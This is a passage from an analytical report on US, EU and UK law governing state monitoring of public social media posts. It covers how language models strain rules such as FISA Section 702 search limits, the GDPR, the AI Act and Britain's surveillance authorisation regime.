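Agencies can read public posts without foreign intelligence powers, but those powers matter when an analyst wants to combine the posts with private messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The government also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for these messages without a warrant.

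Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. A special court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law allows collection until that certification expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute (2026)* reports that the Brennan Center calculates the certification's expiry date as March 17, 2027.

In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to renew Section 702, warning that delay could endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on material collected under it. On November 12, more than 25 civil society groups opposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. They want a court to approve searches for Americans' private communications. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge,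 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the end of the year, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewing it without major reforms.

The FBI's own figures suggest that stricter rules have reduced its searches for Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But language models could make this count less meaningful. According to Just Security, the rules apply when an analyst enters an identifier, such as an American's name or email address. A model asked who is organising a protest could find an American without anyone entering one. A warrant requirement that depended on identifiers would have the same weakness.

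Intelligence reports also replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1," and an analyst must formally request the real name. A model might infer the name from the rest of the report, as other models have identified people in redacted interviews, without leaving a record of a request. There is no public information on how often agencies use models this way. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would tighten several rules, but Just Security argues that Congress should also require agencies to show that search limits and name masking still work when a model reads the data.

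Executive Order 12333 allows broader collection abroad than Section 702 does, sometimes without a particular target, and no court supervises it. A warrant requirement for Section 702 would therefore not cover this other large collection of messages, which is governed by rules the executive branch writes for itself.

### State and city laws

State and city laws generally cannot restrict federal agencies, but they can restrict local police. In 2025, Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. California requires its police to get a warrant for most private electronic communications and many related records, but neither law prevents officers from reading public posts.

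Some cities, including Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco, require elected officials to approve many surveillance technologies before police use them. New York City requires its police department to publish policies on its surveillance tools. This informs residents but doesn't give the city council a veto. How these laws define surveillance technology matters, because police might describe a general-purpose language model as office software even if they use it to profile protesters.

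An old court settlement can be stricter than any of these laws. Memphis agreed in 1978 to stop gathering political intelligence on its residents. Forty years later, a federal judge found that its police had broken the agreement, partly by using a fake Facebook profile to watch activists. Residents of a city without such an agreement would have found it much harder to win a case.

### Finding a critic's home

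Suppose that the invented writer near Clark Park is a US citizen and also wrote the invented post calling for people to find out who arrested a neighbour. An agency wants to know who runs the account:

| Step | Authority the agency needs | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the public posts and infer the neighbourhood | No warrant; a law enforcement purpose for keeping a file on the writer's speech | The Privacy Act |
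| Buy phone records and look for a matching device | No warrant under current agency practice | A possible challenge based on *Chatrie* |
| Subpoena the platform for the account holder's details | A statute that covers the investigation; no judge's approval in advance | A request by the user or platform to block it |
| Obtain private messages from the platform | A warrant based on probable cause | The judge |

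At the first step, the agency could say that it needs to check whether the post is a threat. That would probably justify reading the post and perhaps keeping a short file. It would be a weaker reason to keep ten years of the writer's political opinions after the agency had decided that the post was harmless.

Next, the agency buys location records, which it can do without a judge's approval, and looks for a phone whose movements match the places and dates in the posts. To demand the same records from the writer's phone company, it would ordinarily need a warrant, and a judge might well find that an angry post did not provide probable cause.

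The Stored Communications Act lets an agency subpoena basic account details such as a name, address, phone number and connection records, but the agency still needs a law that authorizes the subpoena for its particular purpose. The demands to Twitter and Meta cited a customs statute about imported goods, which is a poor basis for investigating criticism of immigration officers. Prosecutors investigating a real threat could use a grand jury subpoena instead.

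The writer can ask a court to block the subpoena if the platform gives notice in time. But by then, agents may have used the phone's overnight location to find a particular house and property records to find a name. Winning in court would keep the platform's records private, but the agents would still know the address.

The agents could then knock on the door without a warrant, as any visitor can, but they would generally need a judge's warrant or the resident's consent to go inside. If the model had identified the wrong person, the Privacy Act might offer little help, because agencies can exempt many police databases from its accuracy requirement. If the agents only delivered a warning, a judge might never review how they had found the house.

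## Limits in European and British law

Under European law, a public post is still personal data, and an agency or company needs a legal basis to copy it, store it or run a model over it. In the United States, by contrast, people lose most of their legal protection against having a post read once they publish it.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies, aid agencies and most public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police and prosecutors when they deal with crime, and a separate regulation sets similar rules for the EU's own institutions. None of these laws covers purely private activity, so they offer little protection against a stalker who looks someone up and tells nobody, although criminal law may apply.

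The European Convention on Human Rights is separate from EU law. It protects private life and free expression in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom, and binds their intelligence services.

### When public text is personal data

In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Finnish business that collected income data on 1.2 million people from tax records and sold it by text message. The court held that this counted as processing personal data even though the records were already public. The business could still claim an exemption for journalism.

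Text without a name can also be personal data. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that a visitor's internet address, recorded by a website, is personal data if the website has means of identifying the visitor that it is reasonably likely to use. Under the GDPR, whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends partly on its cost, the time it takes and the available technology. When an AI agent can name some forum users for a few dollars each, posts without usernames are harder to call anonymous, so better models can bring more text under the law.

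A company that monitors posts will usually argue that it has a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people it monitors. Police need a law that gives them the task, and the processing must be necessary for that task. Neither may reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the reason for collecting it, a rule known as purpose limitation. For example, an aid agency that gathered earthquake survivors' posts to plan deliveries could not simply give them to a border force. A legislature could authorise the transfer by law, but the law would have to be necessary and proportionate.

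Enforcing these rules against foreign companies is slow. In 2022, the British data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs from social media for facial recognition, more than £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British law did apply to the company, but left the dispute over the fine unresolved. The ruling should help the regulator act against foreign firms that profile British users from their posts.

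### Inferred facts and automated decisions

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveals someone's ethnic origin, politics, religion, health or sexual orientation. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public." Police may process these kinds of data only when strictly necessary, and they too can rely on the person having made the data public.

The Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the exception applies only if users deliberately chose to make the information accessible to an unlimited number of people, so a post restricted to friends would not qualify. The court also held that if a company collects a mixed batch of data and cannot separate the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole batch.

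The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" is harder to apply to facts that a model infers. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule under which officials' declarations naming their spouses or partners were published online. The court treated the partners' names as sensitive data because they can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, if a model infers someone's religion from posts about fasting and travel, the result is sensitive data. It is doubtful that publishing such posts makes the person's religion "manifestly" public.

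People who disclose a fact about themselves in public do not lose all legal protection for it. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had said at a public event that he was gay. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that this did not allow Meta to use other information about his sexual orientation, gathered outside its platform, to target advertising.

This line of cases could apply too broadly, because a good enough model can infer something sensitive from almost anyone's posts. If the possibility of an inference were enough to make a collection sensitive, most research on social media would need a special justification. A more workable rule would depend on whether the model's user asks for the inference or is likely to make it, but the court has not clearly limited its rulings in this way.

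EU law also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect a person. Having an employee click "approve" does not necessarily exempt an agency from this restriction. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The case concerned the GDPR, but a court could reason similarly about police who visit people mainly because of a model's threat score.

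In 2022, the court also reviewed a system that screens air passengers' booking records for signs of terrorism and serious crime. When staff checked the people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six were false positives. The court allowed screening to continue under strict conditions, including individual human review, but ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human control. A language model with fixed parameters might pass that test. However, the court was also concerned that people could not challenge a result that nobody could explain, and this is a problem for language models whether or not they keep learning.

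### The asylum agency's reports on migrants

The best test of how these principles apply to social media monitoring involved the European Asylum Support Office (EASO), an EU agency in Malta. From 2017, its staff searched social media groups and channels for signs of new migration routes and smuggling offers. EUobserver's *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping* reports that the agency sent weekly findings to member states, the European Commission, the UN refugee agency and Interpol.

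The staff used lists of keywords, often slang, in languages including Arabic, Pashto, Tigrinya, Hausa and Edo, a language spoken in southern Nigeria. They read the posts themselves and translated them without software. The agency argued that it used only public information and left personal data out of its finished reports.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, rejected this defence. Wiewiórowski (2019), who signed the letter *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* as assistant supervisor, found that the agency had no legal basis for the monitoring. The closest provision let it analyse data on a "sudden arrival of large numbers" of people, but the monitoring was permanent. Gathering information about smuggling and trafficking was outside its mandate.

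Removing names at the end did not solve the problem, because staff had already processed personal data to write the reports. One report stated that Arabic speakers had discussed a European version of Islam, so someone must have looked at posts about religion. A sample report that was supposed to contain no personal data included email addresses and a phone number.

Wiewiórowski also objected that the agency took information migrants had often shared to help others travel and used it in reports that helped governments control that travel. The agency had claimed that people could expect this because EU leaders had spoken publicly about combating abuse of the asylum system. He doubted that such statements had reached people who were mostly from outside Europe. The agency had not posted a privacy notice on its website, and few migrants would have checked the website of an agency in Malta for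 one.

He was equally concerned about "group discrimination," in which conclusions about a group harm its members even if nobody misuses any individual's data. In the letter, he also questioned the accuracy of the posts, citing a report that exactly 195 Nigerians had returned home voluntarily from Libya.

The supervisor imposed a temporary ban on September 30, 2019 (EASO, 2019). The ban shows that a regulator can stop monitoring before anyone proves that the monitoring led to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. Under the American rule in *Laird*, the migrants would probably have struggled to get a court to hear their case.

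But the ban rested mainly on the lack of a legal basis. Wiewiórowski noted that member states had shown keen interest in the reports, and he recommended that the agency's next founding regulation explicitly allow the use of publicly available sources, with safeguards. Such a law could remove his main objection, but not his objections about fairness and accuracy.

Frontex, the EU's border agency, cancelled a tender for social media monitoring in November 2019 after the campaign group Privacy International questioned it. The asylum agency's staff have helped develop forecasts based on news events and Google search totals, which do not require reading migrants' posts. In January 2022, the supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime, but within months lawmakers changed Europol's rules so that it could keep much of the data it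 already held.

### Protest records and the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights can find that monitoring goes too far even when a legislature has authorised it. Two of the court's cases involve protesters.

John Catt, a British peace campaigner, attended demonstrations against an arms factory in Brighton. Some of the protests turned disorderly, but no court convicted him of an offence. Police still kept dozens of entries about him in a database on "domestic extremism." Britain's Supreme Court accepted this in 2015, largely because the information came from public events and police had not used it against him.

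In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It accepted that police had reason to collect information about the protests but held that keeping Catt's records with no firm time limit violated his right to private life. The records revealed his political opinions, which required stronger protection. The government argued that reviewing the database would be burdensome, but the court said a state could not rely on the poor design of its own system. Language models weaken the government's argument further, because they can search a large set of files for mentions of a person.

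*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is closer to social media monitoring. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel during routine internet monitoring and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. They arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

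The human rights court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. It accepted that police could use facial recognition against serious crime but saw no pressing need to use it against a peaceful man who had endangered nobody. Under the decision, the seriousness of the offence matters, so it would support identifying someone who posted a credible bomb threat more readily than someone who insulted a minister. It gives less guidance on analysing text alone, because the court treated facial recognition as particularly intrusive.

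The ruling probably changed nothing for other protesters in Moscow. Russia had stopped being a party to the Convention the year before.

### What the AI Act bans

In addition to the rules on data, the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The ban has been in force since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It also covers private companies that make such predictions for police, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

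The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that crime prediction remains legal in other forms. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime if that assessment already relies on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. They can also generally forecast crime by place.

The ban should cover a police force scoring everyone in a city for their risk of rioting, using only their likes, friends and opinions. If a man has posted a photograph of petrol bombs and named a time and place, the force can use a model to help investigate him, because the post is a fact about a possible crime. Between these cases, a force might add a fact such as an old arrest to each profile and claim that the score no longer rests solely on profiling. The European Commission's guidelines address such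 questions but are not binding, so courts will have to decide how much the added fact must contribute to the score.

The law's second tier covers "high-risk" systems, which remain legal. Suppliers must test the systems' accuracy, document how they work and make human oversight possible, and public authorities must assess their effects on fundamental rights before using them. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

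These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week before the deadline, an amending regulation took effect, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for uses such as migration, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* includes law enforcement and border management under the same date. Lawmakers wanted the technical standards to be ready first. For language models that read posts, the resulting position is roughly this:

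| Use | Treatment under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that a person will offend, solely from a profile | Banned | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Profiling a person during a criminal investigation | High-risk | From December 2, 2027 |
| Assessing the security risk of a visa applicant | High-risk | From December 2, 2027 |
| Estimating how many people are on a migration route, without assessing individuals | Probably not high-risk | None |
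| Any use exclusively for national security | Outside the law | None |

The fourth row would probably include a new version of the asylum agency's reports. The list of high-risk migration uses mostly covers decisions about individuals, so it fits poorly with a system that mainly endangers a group. Data protection law would still apply to the posts used to produce the estimate.

The AI Act is also stricter about faces than about text. It bans the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most systems that infer someone's politics or religion from their face or other biometric data. Neither ban covers inferring the same things from ten years of someone's comments, although that would probably be more accurate.

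The national security exclusion covers systems that governments use only for national security, including those run by private contractors. A police force that uses the same tool for ordinary crime must follow the AI Act for that work. Governments have a reasonable argument for the exclusion, since EU treaties leave national security to member states and an intelligence service cannot publish much about its methods. But governments make the initial decision about what counts as national security, and they may be tempted to include a protest movement. The Convention still applies in that case, but the people affected are unlikely to invoke it unless they learn of the surveillance.

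### When British police need authorisation

Britain left the EU but kept data protection laws based on the EU's, and it remains a party to the Convention. Its Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 also covers watching people online. Public authorities should obtain authorisation under the Act for "directed surveillance," which is covert, forms part of a specific investigation and is likely to obtain private information. In a police force, a senior officer rather than a judge gives this authorisation.

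*Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice (accessible)* (2024) explains when officers may need authorisation to look at open profiles. An officer who searches a name once to see whether a suspect is on social media is unlikely to need it. An officer who then decides to monitor the profile or save information from it for an investigation should consider getting authorisation. Even a single visit may require it if the officer plans to record someone's habits, associations or pattern of life.

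This differs sharply from the American approach. Leaving a profile open reduces a person's expectation of privacy but does not always remove it, because they did not publish their posts for covert police use. Under the guidance, public facts can also become private information when someone analyses them together or processes them to generate something new. Working out a writer's neighbourhood from four harmless posts fits that description well.

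Broad searches are much less restricted. According to the code of practice, police who search for the name of an event they are policing would not normally need authorisation, but they might if they searched for a particular group. Researchers who use automated tools to look for common criminal terms do not normally need authorisation either, because their attention to any individual is likely to be "sufficiently cursory."

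That rule is sensible for keyword software, but a language model can search a million accounts for signs of unrest and write a detailed profile of each person it flags in the same operation. Those people then receive more than cursory attention, even though the search is general. The better reading is that police need authorisation before the model starts profiling, though the guidance on automated tools does not address this case directly.

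### The national police unit

In July 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, in northern England. False claims online that he was an asylum seeker helped set off riots in several cities. HMICFRS's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* reports that inspectors interviewed more than 330 people and concluded that police forces were badly prepared for online content during disorder. There is a strong case for detecting future riots earlier, because people attacked hotels housing asylum seekers.

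The government responded by setting up the National Internet Intelligence Investigations team in London. The Independent's *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts* describes the team's task as using officers from across England and Wales to find early signs of unrest. The Home Office strongly denied that it would monitor anti-migrant sentiment, according to News Sniffer's *Police unit in England to monitor online signs of anti-migrant disorder*, an archived news report. Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, called the unit "the beginning of the state controlling free speech."

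Police can look for unrest without profiling anyone. In the College of Policing's *Diary of an internet intelligence investigation researcher*, a police researcher finds a protest that may draw a large crowd to a busy high street, and colleagues use the researcher's assessment to plan staffing. For this they need the time, the place and a rough estimate of the turnout.

The national unit also refers individual posts to local forces. The Free Speech Union's *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026) reports, from figures obtained under freedom of information law, that the unit had referred 106 posts, 50 of them in June 2026, when a murder case led to protests in Southampton. The figures are useful, although the Free Speech Union campaigns against prosecutions for online speech and has supported several people charged after the Southport riots.

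The unit's 106 referrals are few for a national body, and hard to reconcile with the idea that it reports everyone who complains about immigration. But the total does not show how many posts the unit read, whether it used a language model, how many referrals concerned plans for violence rather than only opinions, or what local officers did next. Publishing what the officers did would help settle whether the unit does what the Home Office says.

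### What the inspectors can see

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) checks whether British authorities use covert powers lawfully. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) found generally good compliance in 393 inspections. Police, councils, prisons and other bodies outside the intelligence services authorised directed surveillance 5,814 times in 2024. That total includes traditional work such as following a suspect in the street, so it does not show how often anyone sought authorisation to watch a social media profile. It also excludes monitoring that needs no authorisation.

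Inspectors now also ask authorities how they use AI with their covert powers, including AI features in ordinary office software. The inspectors have to do this extra work with about 4 percent less money than the year before.

IPCO also questioned a new power that, since October 2024, has made it easier for the intelligence services to keep large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A collection of public posts might seem to qualify. When the agencies submitted draft categories of such datasets, IPCO raised concerns about how they had defined them. The government's draft guidance suggested that using data to build machine learning models could support a finding that people have little expectation of privacy in it. IPCO agreed that the use matters but warned that, depending on the model's purpose, it might count against such a finding. This is the right approach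 for posts, since the same archive reveals much more once a model can infer where its writers live.

Inspections also depend on police disclosing what they have done. In 2018, police in Northern Ireland ran an unlawful surveillance operation to identify a journalistic source. They did not tell inspectors about it during the 2019 inspection, according to Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists*. That operation at least had a written authorisation that could be found later. A model's search of public posts may leave no such record if the officer running it decides it was only general monitoring.
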